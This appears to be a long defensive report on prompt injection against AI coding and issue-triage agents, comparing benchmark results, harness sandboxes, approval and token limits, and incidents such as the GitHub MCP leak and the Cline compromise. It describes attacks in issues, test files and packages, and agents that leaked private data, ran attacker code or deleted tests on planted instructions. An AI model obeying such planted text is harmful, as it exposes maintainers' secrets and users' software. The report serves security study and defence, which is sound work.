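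The two cards don't seem to use the same version of the test, so comparing Opus 5's 2.0% with Astra's 8.5% is less reliable than comparing figures within one card. For GPT-5.6 Sol within 15 attempts, Anthropic reports 20.0% and OpenAI reports 27.0%. The choice of attacks or the settings may differ.

Anthropic also publishes results for coding alone, using an adaptive attacker, which adjusts its attacks to the model's responses. According to VentureBeat, Gray Swan's attack tool succeeded against Opus 4.8 on 7.03% of single attempts without safeguards and 2.09% with them. Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, reports 0.41% for Claude Fable 5, from a test with 200 attempts per scenario. The blog compares this with the 2.09% for Opus 4.8, so the Fable 5 figure presumably includes safeguards too.

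| Model | Attack | Extra safeguards | Attempts counted | Attacker succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Adaptive, coding | Off | 1 | 7.03% |
| Opus 4.8 | Adaptive, coding | On | 1 | 2.09% |
| Fable 5 | Adaptive, coding | Probably on | Probably 1 | 0.41% |
| Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | Unclear | 15 | 2.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan benchmark | On | 15 | 8.5% |

These results are all self-reported, and even where Gray Swan supplied the attacks, the developer decided which results to publish. The two rows for Opus 4.8 are the most useful for judging how far to trust the model, because they separate it from its safeguards. The safeguards stopped about 70% of the attacks that got past the model, and a project that runs the model without them wouldn't have that protection.

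Projects don't always run the strongest model. Labelling issues is quick, repetitive work, the kind Anthropic sells its small Haiku models for. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's frontier models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use, in tests that mostly left out extra safeguards. It did worse than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on Gray Swan's benchmark, but mainly when operating a graphical interface, which a triage agent rarely needs to do.

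Low injection rates are weak evidence of how an agent will handle an issue whose harmful step is the task itself. If the agent treats the issue as its assignment, the defence depends on whether it refuses malicious assignments, which developers test separately. A model can be strong on one test and weak on the other. Anthropic found that Opus 5.5, though resistant to injection, refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared in Claude Code and computer use. Opus 5.5 also helped with legitimate security work at the highest rate. Haiku 5.5 refused 84.3% of malicious requests in Claude Code, up from 66.6% for Haiku 4.5. Those requests included writing malware and building covert monitoring software, which are easier to recognise as harmful than a bad patch described as a bug fix.

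### Resistance and useful work in CodeIPI

CodeIPI is closer to an agent's daily work than most of the developers' benchmarks, and Inspect Evals publishes the method for scoring each run. It has 35 attacks, plus ten bug-fixing tasks with no attack that show whether an agent refuses legitimate work. Ten of the attacks are in the issue text, ten in code comments, ten in READMEs and five in configuration files. Fifteen state the malicious instruction plainly, and 20 present it as coming from someone in authority.

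Inspect Evals bases its scoring mostly on evidence of what the agent did. It plants fake secrets in the environment and counts a leak if the agent reveals one. Each command the attacker wants run contains a unique marker, and the scorer searches the agent's tool calls for it. The scorer also compares fingerprints of the workspace files before and after the run to detect lasting changes. Attempts to steal data can't succeed because the agent has no network connection, but they still count. A separate language model judges whether the agent explicitly flagged the attack.

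Inspect Evals published results for five models in April 2026, with a defensive instruction in the prompt. Converted from percentages to counts, they are:

| Model | Attacks resisted (of 35) | Tasks completed (of 45) | Resisted any attack and completed the task (of 45) | Attacks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24 | 45 | 34 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 31 | 45 | 41 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 30 | 33 | 28 | 0 |
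| GPT-4.1 | 34 | 41 | 40 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 30 | 20 | 18 | 0 |

None of the models refused a clean task. Resistance should be judged alongside task completion, because an agent that gets stuck early may never reach the planted instruction or manage to carry it out, and that would still count as resistance in the benchmark. GPT-4o mini resisted as many attacks as GPT-4o but finished fewer than half of its tasks.

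Sonnet 4.6 resisted 31 attacks, up from 24 for Sonnet 4, and completed no less work. GPT-4.1 resisted more attacks than GPT-4o and completed more work. Resistance and completed work can evidently improve together, as the reinforcement learning is meant to ensure. However, the samples are small and the models are several generations old.

Attacks in the issue text remained among the harder ones to resist. Sonnet 4 resisted five of ten, GPT-4o eight and GPT-4.1 nine. Sonnet 4.6 also resisted nine, if the attack it flagged counts as resisted. Inspect Evals suggests that text in the bug report has more influence than text in a README because an agent has to read the report closely to do its job.

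The published resistance may be slightly too high, because the scorer for data theft didn't check the results of tool calls for the fake secrets and so may have missed some leaks. Inspect Evals corrected the scorer five days after reporting these results.

Sonnet 4.6 resisted 89% of CodeIPI's attacks but only 59% of IssueTrojanBench's. CodeIPI's defensive prompt may account for some of the gap. A more likely reason is that training against prompt injection teaches a model to notice instructions that don't belong in the task. This helps more with CodeIPI's unrelated commands than with IssueTrojanBench's harmful steps, which are presented as part of the repair.

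### Resisting an attack and warning the user

CodeIPI recorded one explicit warning in 175 attacks across all five models. An agent that silently ignores a malicious issue protects the current run but leaves the issue in place for the next agent, which may be weaker. If the first agent warns the maintainer, they can delete the issue and block the account that posted it.

*Beyond the Payload* measures the two outcomes separately in a benchmark called CIPR (Coding In Poisoned Repos). Researchers at Zhejiang University and Tsinghua University planted code that steals a secret in the files of 20 real projects, not in an issue. They gave the agent permission to do anything without asking, and asked it to set up the project, run its tests, fix a bug or add a feature. They varied the wording of the request and the standing instructions. The main experiment ran GPT-5.4 in Codex 1,920 times.

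An attack counted as successful if the secret reached a mock server. An alert meant that the agent called the planted content suspicious, warned the user or refused to run it. A run could therefore have both a successful attack and an alert, only one of them, or neither.

The attack succeeded in 45.5% of runs when the user asked the agent to run the tests, 24.9% for setting up the project, 14.8% for adding a feature and 8.6% for fixing a bug. Among runs in which the agent had read the poisoned file, the attack succeeded 51.3% of the time for testing and 26.4% for setup, so exposure to the file doesn't explain the gap between the two tasks. The agent raised an alert in 11.3% of those testing runs and 35.7% of those setup runs. In the JavaScript project axios, an agent asked to install the software inspected the configuration, noticed a suspicious installation step and raised an alert. An agent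 asked to get the same project's tests passing treated the poisoned test file as part of the test setup and ran it.

Some attacks failed without any judgement by the model. Attacks succeeded less often when the agent was given a very short request. In one pair of runs, the agent with the full request ran six test commands and triggered the attack, while the agent with the short request ran two and never reached the poisoned test. The second agent gave no warning and avoided the attack only because it did less work. A low attack success rate can therefore overstate how well a model detects danger.

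Warnings can also come too late. When the researchers gave the agent explicit security rules, such as a ban on running unverified code, it raised more alerts. The attack success rate didn't fall significantly, though, often because the agent raised the alert only after running the malicious code. The researchers recommend that the system around the model stop execution when the model flags something suspicious.

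### One success in many attempts

The main objection to relying on refusal is that refusal is probabilistic. A model that refuses one attack may accept a slightly different one, and the attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At a 1% success rate, the attacker has a better than even chance of succeeding within 69 attempts and about a 63% chance within 100.

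The 1% success rate is a realistic starting point. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that rate for an adaptive attacker against an Anthropic model and describes it as a meaningful risk, not a solved problem. If the rate were cut to 0.1%, an attacker would still have even odds of succeeding after about 690 attempts.

Real attempts aren't independent, so the formula can be badly wrong. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports attack success rates against Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. If the attempts were independent, the rates would have been about 38% after ten and 99% after 100. For Opus 5, the rate rose from 0.2% after one attempt to 2.0% after 15, compared with the 3% that independence predicts.

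Sending the same failed request again may achieve very little, since a model's answer to a given request hardly seemed to vary in IssueTrojanBench. Repeated attempts may also add little because some situations are much easier to attack than others. Suppose that every attack succeeds on one project in a hundred and none succeeds on the other 99. The average success rate is 1%, and a hundred attempts on a randomly chosen project still have only a 1% chance of success. This helps a single project more than it helps GitHub as a whole, because an attacker who doesn't care which project he hits can try a hundred projects once each.

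An attacker who learns from failures, however, can make the tenth attempt better than the first, and prompt injection defences that looked strong when published have often weakened once attackers adapted to them. Even a perfect score can therefore overstate a model's resistance. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Opus 4.6 in a constrained coding environment failed in all 200 attempts. Yet an adaptive attacker succeeded against Opus 4.8, a later model, on 7.03% of single attempts in coding. The newer model may have been weaker, but it seems more likely that the test was harder, in which case the earlier result partly reflected the testers' choice of attacks.

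Developers don't claim to have solved prompt injection. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that it may never be fully solved, as reported in The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Anthropic's documentation for its managed agents states that model behaviour is not a security control, according to Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026).

Defenders of the model's role can reply that the 63% figure assumes nobody notices the attacker. Suppose instead that each failed attempt has a 10% chance of getting the attacker blocked. Each attempt then succeeds with probability 0.01 and leads to a block with probability 0.99 × 0.10 = 0.099. The attacker's chance of ever succeeding is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.099), or about 9%, however long the attempts continue. A limit of ten attempts would have nearly the same effect. The GitHub census found only 43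 confirmed attacks in issues and pull requests in total, so none of the attackers it found came close to 100 attempts.

This reply depends on models flagging attacks, and the ones in CodeIPI rarely did. Sonnet 4.6 flagged one of the 31 attacks it resisted, about 3%. At that rate, the same calculation gives the attacker a 24% chance of eventual success, assuming that someone acts on every warning. With GPT-4.1, which flagged nothing, the chance would stay at 63% after 100 attempts. Blocking can also fail if the attacker opens a new account or practises on his own copy of the agent, where the project never sees his failures.

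## The case for enforcing limits in the harness

A model's low average failure rate doesn't help a project much against an attacker who has already practised on his own copy of the agent. People who put the defence in the harness therefore assume that the model will sometimes follow malicious instructions, and try to prevent harm when it does. If the operating system blocks every connection to unknown servers, the attacker can't get one through by rewording the issue or trying again.

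*GitInject* (2026), a study of injection attacks on AI agents in build pipelines, uses Simon Willison's term "lethal trifecta" for the combination that makes such attacks dangerous: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with the outside world. An agent that works on strangers' issues has to read untrusted content, but a harness can take away its access to private data or its connection to the outside world.

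Vaughan stresses that none of the blocks in IssueTrojanBench came from a harness, so the argument here is about what a harness can do when it is set up to enforce limits.

### Limits that the operating system enforces

A coding agent's commands run as ordinary programs, which can open files only through the operating system. A file-system sandbox defines which folders those commands may read or change, and the operating system rejects any other file request. Programs started by the agent's commands inherit the same limits, so a test script can't reach a file that the agent's own command couldn't.

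A network limit similarly denies all connections or allows only listed destinations. Claude Code does this with a proxy, a relay program outside the sandbox that all traffic from sandboxed commands must pass through. Anthropic argues that file and network limits are both necessary because without network limits, a compromised agent could send out the developer's login keys, and without file limits, it could escape the sandbox and regain network access.

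The table gives the defaults in mid-2026. The Claude Code defaults come from Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, and most of the Codex defaults come from OpenAI. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a study of 40 coding-agent harnesses, reports that Codex leaves read access broadly open.

| | Claude Code | Codex, run locally |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Off until the user enables it | On |
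| Where commands can write | The working folder | Typically the current project |
| What commands can read | Almost the whole computer | Broadly open |
| Network | Asks the user about each new destination | Off |

Codex is stricter on a first run, since Claude Code users have to know that the sandbox exists to use it. Both leave a large gap in their limits on reading files. By default, a command in Claude Code's sandbox can read the files where developers commonly keep cloud credentials and login keys. Users can block access to those files, and OpenAI says Codex users can also make chosen files unreadable.

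Claude Code's sandbox also leaves some actions unrestricted. If software the sandbox depends on is missing, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands without the sandbox, unless an administrator has configured it to stop instead. When a command fails because of the sandbox, the model may ask to rerun it outside the sandbox, which requires approval. Anthropic notes that the sandbox covers shell commands but not everything else in a session, so other built-in tools need their own rules.

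### Approvals, protected files and checks on tool calls

Approval prompts needn't cover every command. Claude Code can run sandboxed commands without asking and prompt the user only when a command needs to go outside the sandbox. OpenAI recommends a similar arrangement as the lower-risk way to automate Codex on a developer's machine. Codex can also send approval requests to a second model instead of a person. OpenAI says this changes the reviewer but doesn't widen the sandbox or open the network.

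Approval stops a harmful action only if the action triggers an approval request and the reviewer can see what is wrong with it. A command that stays inside the sandbox may never reach a reviewer.

A sandbox would be easy to defeat if the agent could edit the file that configures it. Codex therefore keeps its settings folder and Git's internal records read-only, even though both are inside the project that the agent may edit. Claude Code also checks for changes to protected files, but not when a user starts it with permission checks disabled. Standing instructions such as CLAUDE.md, the target of the configuration attack in IssueTrojanBench, are harder to lock because developers often ask the agent to update them.

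Some harnesses also have a project trust setting that controls whether they load a repository's settings and instructions. This helps against files that were already malicious when the agent started.

The harness can also check each tool call against rules before running it. These rules can include an allowlist of commands that may run and a denylist of commands that may not. Claude Code applies such rules to all its tools, and in one mode it also uses a separate classifier to check whether an action looks safe. These checks examine the text of a command, whereas the operating system checks what the running program tries to do. Anthropic notes that the sandbox therefore still works even if an allowed command does more than its name suggests.

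### An unfamiliar package under three settings

Suppose a stranger reports that a project's tests fail because a small helper package is missing. The stranger owns the package, which contains a script that runs during installation. The model treats the report as true and sends the harness a request to install the package.

With the sandbox's network access off, the package manager can't reach the registry, the public server that distributes packages, so the installation fails and the script never reaches the agent's machine. The agent may still add the package's name to the project's dependency list, which is an ordinary project file, so protecting the project depends on whoever reviews the patch. If a maintainer merges the change, the next automated build with network access will download the package and run the script there.

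Closing the network would also block legitimate installations. Zhu and colleagues tested a similar case, in which a repair required packages from a registry and installing them also sent data to an attacker. With Claude Code's network open, the attack succeeded in every check. With the network closed, it succeeded in none, but the pass rate for checks on the legitimate work fell from 96% to 76%.

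If the sandbox allows access to the package registry, legitimate installations work, but the stranger's script can also run inside the sandbox. The script can't contact the stranger's server or change files outside the project. But under Claude Code's defaults it can read the developer's login keys, and it can leave code in the project folder. That code could later run outside the sandbox, for instance when the developer runs the tests in his own terminal.

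**A person approves each command.** The approval prompt shows a command to install an unfamiliar package, which is normal when an agent is repairing a missing dependency. A maintainer who looks the package up and finds that it was published yesterday will probably refuse, but one who has already approved thirty commands that morning may not check. If he approves the command, the script runs with whatever access the sandbox allows. Without a sandbox, the only safeguard is his judgement of the package name.

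### Keeping the issue from choosing the action

All of these limits apply after the model has chosen an action. A more ambitious design is meant to keep a stranger's text from influencing that choice. The best-known example is CaMeL, which researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025.

CaMeL divides the work between two models. The first receives the user's request but none of the untrusted material, and it writes a short program that sets which tools are called and in what order. The second extracts information from the untrusted material but has no tools. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each piece of information came from, and checks it against security rules before passing it to a tool.

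A labelling agent could work well this way. The program would fetch the issue, have the second model pick one of the project's labels, and apply that label. A malicious issue might get the wrong label, but it couldn't make the agent copy an access token, as #28575 was written to do, because no step in the program touches the token.

The design suits bug repair much less well. The planning model must write its program before seeing the issue, but the issue determines which files to open and what to change. If the program amounts to "do what the issue asks", the stranger who wrote the issue is again choosing the actions. A developer could read the issue and write a detailed request, but that would do part of the agent's work. Even a perfect separation wouldn't have prevented the Django patch, because editing that file was a legitimate step.

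Later designs have tried to make the idea more practical. *CapLite* (2026) tested CaMeL and DRIFT on 15 open-weight models, most of them small. DRIFT combines a planner, a validator and a component that isolates injected text. The tasks came from AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, chat, banking and travel work, with 949 pairings of a task and an attack. No attacks succeeded against some models, but four of those protected by DRIFT and one protected by CaMeL also scored below 10% on their tasks, with or without an attack. Because these models could hardly do anything, the absence of successful attacks is weak evidence that the defenses worked.

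CaMeL needs a strong planning model, and a small model may not be good enough. CapLite avoids this problem because the model doesn't write any of the security machinery. For coding agents, Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026) built CapScope, which gives an agent authority over particular capabilities through hooks in an existing harness. According to Zhu and colleagues, CapScope's evaluation covered one harness and five Python repair tasks, which is too little to show how it would handle the varied work in a real issue tracker.

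### Testing the limits off and on

The best evidence on ordinary harness limits comes from HarnessSecurity-Bench (October 2026). Zhu and colleagues first looked for ten security mechanisms in each of 40 harnesses. One of the ten, automatic approval, removes a protection. Excluding automatic approval, they confirmed 175 cases in which a harness has a protection. In 83 of those cases, the user has to switch it on.

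They then tested nine of the mechanisms in six harnesses: Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, gptme, Qwen Code and GitHub Copilot. Every harness ran the same model, GLM-5.2. The 23 tasks included repairing a dependency list, parsing configuration files and triaging incidents. In each, the user asked for legitimate work, but material the agent encountered, such as documentation or a reply from a service, presented a harmful action as a routine step. Each combination of task, harness and setting ran ten times, for 2,500 planned runs in all.

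The percentages are shares of checks, not of runs. One task has five checks for harmful effects, such as whether the agent posted a build token or deleted recovery files, and nine for the work the user wanted. If the agent does two of the five harmful things in a run, the attack rate counts two successes out of five for that run.

| Limit | Harnesses compared | Attack success, limit off | Attack success, limit on | Task success, limit off | Task success, limit on |
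|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review of permission requests | 6 | 95.6% | 29.2% | 95.4% | 77.1% |
| Network isolation | 6 | 57.1% | 0.8% | 90.9% | 66.4% |
| Read-only mode | 6 | 8.3% | 0.8% | 69.8% | 35.8% |
| Command allowlist | 6 | 98.1% | 50.0% | 99.2% | 97.7% |
| Command denylist | 4 | 41.7% | 1.3% | 94.6% | 99.8% |
| Path restriction | 4 | 95.0% | 46.9% | 81.6% | 81.9% |
| Permissions for external tools | 6 | 82.2% | 54.2% | 73.3% | 73.9% |
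| Project trust | 5 | 75.3% | 40.3% | 100% | 80.0% |
| Filter for planted instructions | 1 | 26.7% | 23.3% | 85.0% | 83.1% |

Each row comes from different tasks and attacks, so the rows can't be used to rank the limits. They do show that harness limits can stop many attacks even when the model follows malicious instructions. When permission requests weren't reviewed, GLM-5.2 did nearly everything the attackers wanted.

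Some of the averages combine very different results. Path restriction, which confines the agent to certain folders, cut attack success from 100% to zero in Codex and from 90% to zero in gptme. It left the rate at 97.5% in Claude Code and barely changed it in Qwen Code. The attacks used helper programs to write or delete files outside the permitted folders. Codex's restriction is an operating-system sandbox, which also applies to helper programs. The restrictions tested in Claude Code and Qwen Code may have covered only the agent's own file tools, which would explain the result. A user who saw "path restriction: on" in both Codex and Claude Code would have had no reason to expect this difference.

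Permissions for external tools also produced two distinct results, which the average of 54.2% obscures. In two of the three tasks, the attacker wanted the agent to use a privileged tool that the work didn't require. Blocking such tools cut attack success from 83% to 8%. In the third task, the agent had to reconcile records in a database, and false records there led it to delete evidence and change policies. Attack success fell only from 82% to 77%, because the agent could still do the damage with the tools it was allowed to use.

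The table shows a large drop in task success under read-only mode, but nearly all of it came from a task that involved building software, where success fell from 82% to 25%. In the other task, an audit, it fell only from 54% to 50%. A triage agent that only reads issues and reports on them could probably run read-only with little loss in task success.

The loss under project trust came entirely from Gemini CLI, which refused to start in a project that the user had marked untrusted. The other four harnesses kept their perfect task scores, while attack success fell from 75.8% to 50.4%.

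### Results for issue triage

One of the 23 tasks was issue triage, but its attack was more like poisoning a linked source than poisoning a bug report. While the agent investigated an incident, replies and records from the services it consulted contained instructions to submit original logs and attachments, redirect notifications or publish source code. Zhu and colleagues used the task to test filters that detect planted instructions or mark them as suspicious.

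| Harness | Filter | Harmful checks met (of 30) | Task checks passed (of 80) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Always on | 4 | 80 |
| Gemini CLI | Always on | 0 | 80 |
| gptme | Off | 7 | 71 |
| gptme | On | 5 | 78 |
| Codex CLI | Unclear | 8 | 80 |
| Qwen Code | Unclear | 1 | 79 |
| GitHub Copilot | None | 6 | 79 |

Only gptme could be compared with its filter off and on, and a change from seven to five could easily be chance. The filter adds a warning when it finds recognisable injection phrases, so an attack written as an ordinary handoff procedure contains little that it can detect. It also leaves the decision to the model, much as spotlighting did in IssueTrojanBench.

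The totals here ranged from zero to eight across harnesses, although the model was the same in all of them. In IssueTrojanBench, moving a model to another harness didn't change its number of unsafe actions. The samples here are small, and three checks from a single run aren't independent, so the exact order of the harnesses means little. But a harness can evidently affect what a model does even without blocking anything, perhaps through its prompt or the way it presents a tool's output.

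None of these harnesses completed much less triage work. That is encouraging for projects that want to label and investigate issues automatically, but the task didn't test the network and file limits that would have contained a successful attack.

### When the model has already agreed

*RepoGuardBench* (Li, 2026) measures what a model tries to do separately from what it manages to do. It tests local agents on 94 repair tasks, with harmless stand-ins for attacks placed in issue bodies, READMEs, code comments, test logs and agent rules files. The main experiment covered four sizes of the open-weight model Qwen2.5-Coder and eight lightweight defences in 2,340 runs.

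The smallest model never attempted the planted action, while the larger ones attempted it in 22%, 58% and 83% of cases, in order of increasing size. These models date from 2024, and developers have since trained newer ones to resist injection, but the pattern supports the worry that a model better at following instructions will also follow the attacker's.

Under a strict sandbox, only 2.1% of attacks succeeded. In most of these, an agent followed a planted rule file and deleted tests. The sandbox allowed this because it checked where the agent was writing, and a repair agent is allowed to write in the test folder. A rule about file paths can't distinguish removing an obsolete test from removing one that would have caught the attacker's change.

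A sandbox can do much worse than 2.1% if it contains what the attacker wants. *CIBER* (Ba, Li and Li, 2026) tested the same model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, in two agents that write and execute code. OpenInterpreter gives the model direct access to a terminal. OpenCodeInterpreter scans the code for forbidden constructs, then runs it in a sandbox.

| Attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo | OpenInterpreter | OpenCodeInterpreter |
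|---|---|---|
| False conversation history | 87.1% | 66.9% |
| Direct prompt injection | 67.5% | 62.0% |
| Indirect prompt injection | 69.6% | 72.4% |
| Backdoor in the system prompt | 28.5% | 38.0% |
| Overall | 63.2% | 60.0% |

Ba and colleagues conclude that a secure design provides a "safety floor". The 20-point drop for false conversation history supports this conclusion, but the overall difference is only about three points, and two of the four attacks succeeded more often against the protected agent.

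The indirect injection row doesn't compare OpenInterpreter and OpenCodeInterpreter fairly, because the researchers attacked them differently. In OpenInterpreter, they altered the results that the model read, and the model could still decline to write the harmful code. In OpenCodeInterpreter, they replaced the model's code with the attacker's just before it ran, so the model could not refuse. The 72.4% is therefore a fairly direct measure of how often this harness lets an attack through after a model has complied. The scanner and the sandbox together stopped at most 28% of the attacks, probably because many of the attacks involved reading or changing files inside the sandbox.

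CIBER also has a result that supports the other side. The lowest overall attack success rate, 48.0%, came from GPT-5-mini in the unprotected agent, because the model refused more often. All the models compared are now old, so the result is better evidence of that harness's weakness than of how current models behave.

### Costs, gaps and replies

People who approve dozens of routine requests a day stop reading them. Developers of both products try to prevent this by asking for approval less often. OpenAI says its own policy for Codex is to let low-risk everyday actions run freely inside a bounded environment and to stop riskier ones for review. If the sandbox handles the routine commands, few enough prompts remain that people can read each one carefully.

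A reviewing model doesn't get tired, but an attacker can try to mislead it. The reviewer in HarnessSecurity-Bench was a second model, Qwen3.8-27B, so the results don't show how well human reviewers would do. With this reviewer, Gemini CLI had 3.3% attack success and 94.6% task success. Qwen Code stopped every attack but passed only half its task checks. Codex kept nearly all its useful work but allowed 81.7% of the attacks, most likely because it asks for review only when an action needs to leave the sandbox, and many of the harmful actions didn't need to. All six harnesses used the same reviewer, so the choice of which actions to review seems to matter at least as much as the reviewer.

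Network allowlists have a different weakness. An agent can still leak data through an approved site, such as the one hosting the project's code, because an attacker may have an account there. Claude Code's built-in proxy checks the site's name but doesn't inspect encrypted traffic, so it can't distinguish a legitimate upload from a leak. Anthropic suggests a custom proxy for organisations that need to inspect traffic. A simpler precaution is to prevent the agent from reading secrets, so that it can't leak them. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes Codex permission profiles, which combine file and network rules for this sort of purpose. A sandbox doesn't reduce the permissions attached to a token that the project gives the agent.

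Lost usefulness is the easiest drawback to measure. Network isolation reduced task success by 24.5 percentage points in HarnessSecurity-Bench, enough that many developers would turn it off. But 161 of the 162 task checks lost required the network. On checks of local code, the agents passed 436 of 480, compared with 437 before. A project that installs its dependencies before the agent starts should therefore lose much less than 24.5 points. This doesn't help when the repair needs a new package, because a person then has to make the decision that the attacker hoped the agent would make.

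Command filters interfere less with the agent's work. The denylist even raised task success, partly because some of the blocked attacks would have put secret keys into the agent's report and spoiled it. But a denylist stops only what its author thought of, so its 1.3% attack success rate is weak evidence of how well it would stop an attacker who has read the list. In 2026 tests, agents sometimes got past filters that match a command's text by using an allowed command to perform the forbidden action. Supporters of harness limits can accept this and still rely on the operating system, which blocks the resulting file access or connection whatever command led to it.

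A model that fails 1% of the time will probably refuse the next attempt, but a gap in the harness stays open on every attempt, for everyone who uses the same settings. The gap is easier to find and close, though. A developer can test whether a command in the sandbox can read his keys, block access to the file, and test again, which he can't do with a model's tendency to act on a malicious bug report.

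Enforcement still depends on people leaving it on. Administrators can require Claude Code's sandbox and stop the model from retrying commands outside it. But Anthropic notes that developers can add to the list of commands that run without the sandbox, and administrators can't lock that list. A developer annoyed by a broken build tool could exempt it permanently, and an attacker would then only need to use a malicious issue to persuade the agent to use that tool.

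## The case for limiting what reaches the agent and what it may do

A sandbox does not change the permissions of an agent's tokens. If a triage agent has a token that can publish releases, somebody gave it that token, probably long before any attack and perhaps by copying an example workflow. Some people therefore favour workflow controls, which a project sets before the agent runs, so that an attacker who fools the agent gains little.

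### Who can start the agent

Malicious text can't affect an agent that never starts. *GitInject* used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to devise attacks, including one against an agent that automatically repairs failed tests. A planted error message would get the agent to move a project's release tag, which marks the version that users download, to unreviewed code. The attack worked in all five runs from the repository owner's account. From an outsider's copy of the repository, the workflow never ran, because it first checks for information that GitHub leaves out of events from such copies. The check may not have been intended as a defense, but it worked regardless of the model or the attack's wording.

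Limiting who can start the agent also helps when an outsider submits an enormous pull request description to run up the owner's bill. In *GitInject*, such a run cost the owner $1.11 in model charges when the agent complied with the text and $0.32 when it refused. The model has to read the text before it can refuse, so only a cap on input size or a limit on who can start the agent avoids the charge.

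In an open project, such a rule excludes the outsiders whose reports most need sorting. GitHub can instead hold an outsider's workflow run until a maintainer approves it, but a maintainer who reads every report before the agent does has already done much of the triage. The maintainer may also approve an issue without seeing text hidden in it. Once the run is approved, this control doesn't limit what the agent does.

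### Filtering by author and by format

A project can also let the agent start but withhold some of the text from it. GitHub's Copilot agent, for example, doesn't receive comments from people without write access. GitHub records which account wrote each comment, so software can apply this rule without using a model.

Trusting text because of what it claims about itself is a much weaker defense. Nakibly and Babo found projects whose agents leave hidden notes for one another in public threads. These notes include 47 markers, across ten projects, that record approvals or bypassed checks. Anyone who can comment can type the same marker, so an agent that acts on these notes should check which account posted them.

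Author filtering loses useful information, since outsiders' comments often contain steps to reproduce a bug or mention that it happens only on Windows. When an outsider wrote the issue itself, removing its body would also remove the agent's task.

A format filter removes hidden text and needs few resources to run. When Nakibly and Babo replayed real attacks with such a filter, no agent complied. But about two thirds of the hidden text for AI agents that they found in issues, pull requests and comments came from projects coordinating their own agents. Stripping every HTML comment would break those systems, so these projects would have to remove only outsiders' hidden text. Filtering also doesn't stop visible requests, which worked just as well as hidden ones in IssueTrojanBench.

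### Least privilege, and a reading job without a token

Least privilege means giving a program only the access its task requires. A GitHub workflow file can limit what a job's temporary token may do. For example, it can let the token read code and edit issues but not push changes. The file also determines which jobs receive which secrets.

A project can go further by separating the job that reads from the job that writes. To label issues, the reading job would run the model on the stranger's text, with no shell and no token that can change anything, and return one short answer. The writing job would be an ordinary script with permission to add labels. It would apply the answer if it matched one of the project's labels and discard it otherwise. This check is essential, because a script that acts on whatever the model writes gives the attacker the Prompt-to-Script route that Wang and colleagues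 described.

Restricting the output also limits leaks. If the model must choose exactly one of 32 labels, its answer carries at most log₂ 32 = 5 bits of information, less than a typical password character. A free-text comment could carry a whole private file. An attacker could collect five bits at a time by opening many issues, but only if the job that reads the issues had access to something secret.

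With these limits, the agent can't write a helpful reply to the person who reported the bug unless a maintainer approves each reply. An attacker can still get their own issue mislabelled, perhaps as urgent. Someone also has to maintain two jobs and a list of permitted answers, which is a lot to ask of a volunteer who installed the agent to save time.

### A token for the whole account

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) described an early demonstration of what an attacker can do when a token grants too much access. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way to connect a model to outside tools, and GitHub's MCP server lets an assistant work with the repositories its user can access. Invariant Labs set up an account with a public repository and several private ones, then posted a malicious issue in the public one. When the user asked Claude 4 Opus to look at the open issues,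 it read the private repositories and opened a public pull request containing what it found, including the user's salary and plans to move abroad.

The task required access to one public repository, but the agent could reach all of the user's repositories. Willison (2025) called the case an example of his lethal trifecta. The agent ran in Claude Desktop, which by default asks the user to confirm each tool call, so an attentive user could have stopped the leak. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* reports that the researchers suspect many users choose "always allow" instead.

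Invariant Labs said that the server's code wasn't at fault and that GitHub couldn't solve the problem by patching it. It recommended limiting the agent to the repositories it needs, with a rule that blocks access to a second repository in the same session. Invariant Labs sells software that enforces such rules, so it had an interest in this conclusion, but the rule would have stopped the attack regardless of what the issue contained. The rule would also stop an agent from comparing an application with a library kept in another repository, which is a common reason to give an agent wide access.

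### The compromise of Cline

Cline, an open-source coding agent, was compromised in February 2026. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers had added a workflow in which Claude triaged every new issue. Anyone with a GitHub account could trigger the workflow by opening an issue. It put the issue's title directly into Claude's prompt and gave Claude access to a shell.

Security researcher Adnan Khan found the flaw and published it in *Clinejection*. He tested it on a copy of the repository, using an issue title that presented installing a package as a step before triage. Claude Opus 4.5 installed the package in every test, which let Khan run code of his choice inside the workflow. The same model had resisted more than 95% of single attempts in the injection test that The Decoder reported. A request to install something may look more like normal work than the attacks in that test did.

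Cline's maintainers had partly followed least privilege. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) reports that the triage job's token could read the code and edit issues but couldn't push changes, and that the source repository was never compromised. The job didn't have the release secrets either, which Willison (2026) notes should have limited the damage. But workflows in a GitHub repository can share a cache of saved files, and Cline's nightly release job loaded software from that cache. An attacker running code in the triage job could replace those files, and the release job would then run them with access to the publishing tokens.

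Cline also required a maintainer's approval for production releases and told Khan that this had reduced the exposure. But the rule covered only one workflow. Someone with the nightly tokens could have published a production version without approval, because those tokens also worked for production and the marketplaces accepted a valid token from anywhere.

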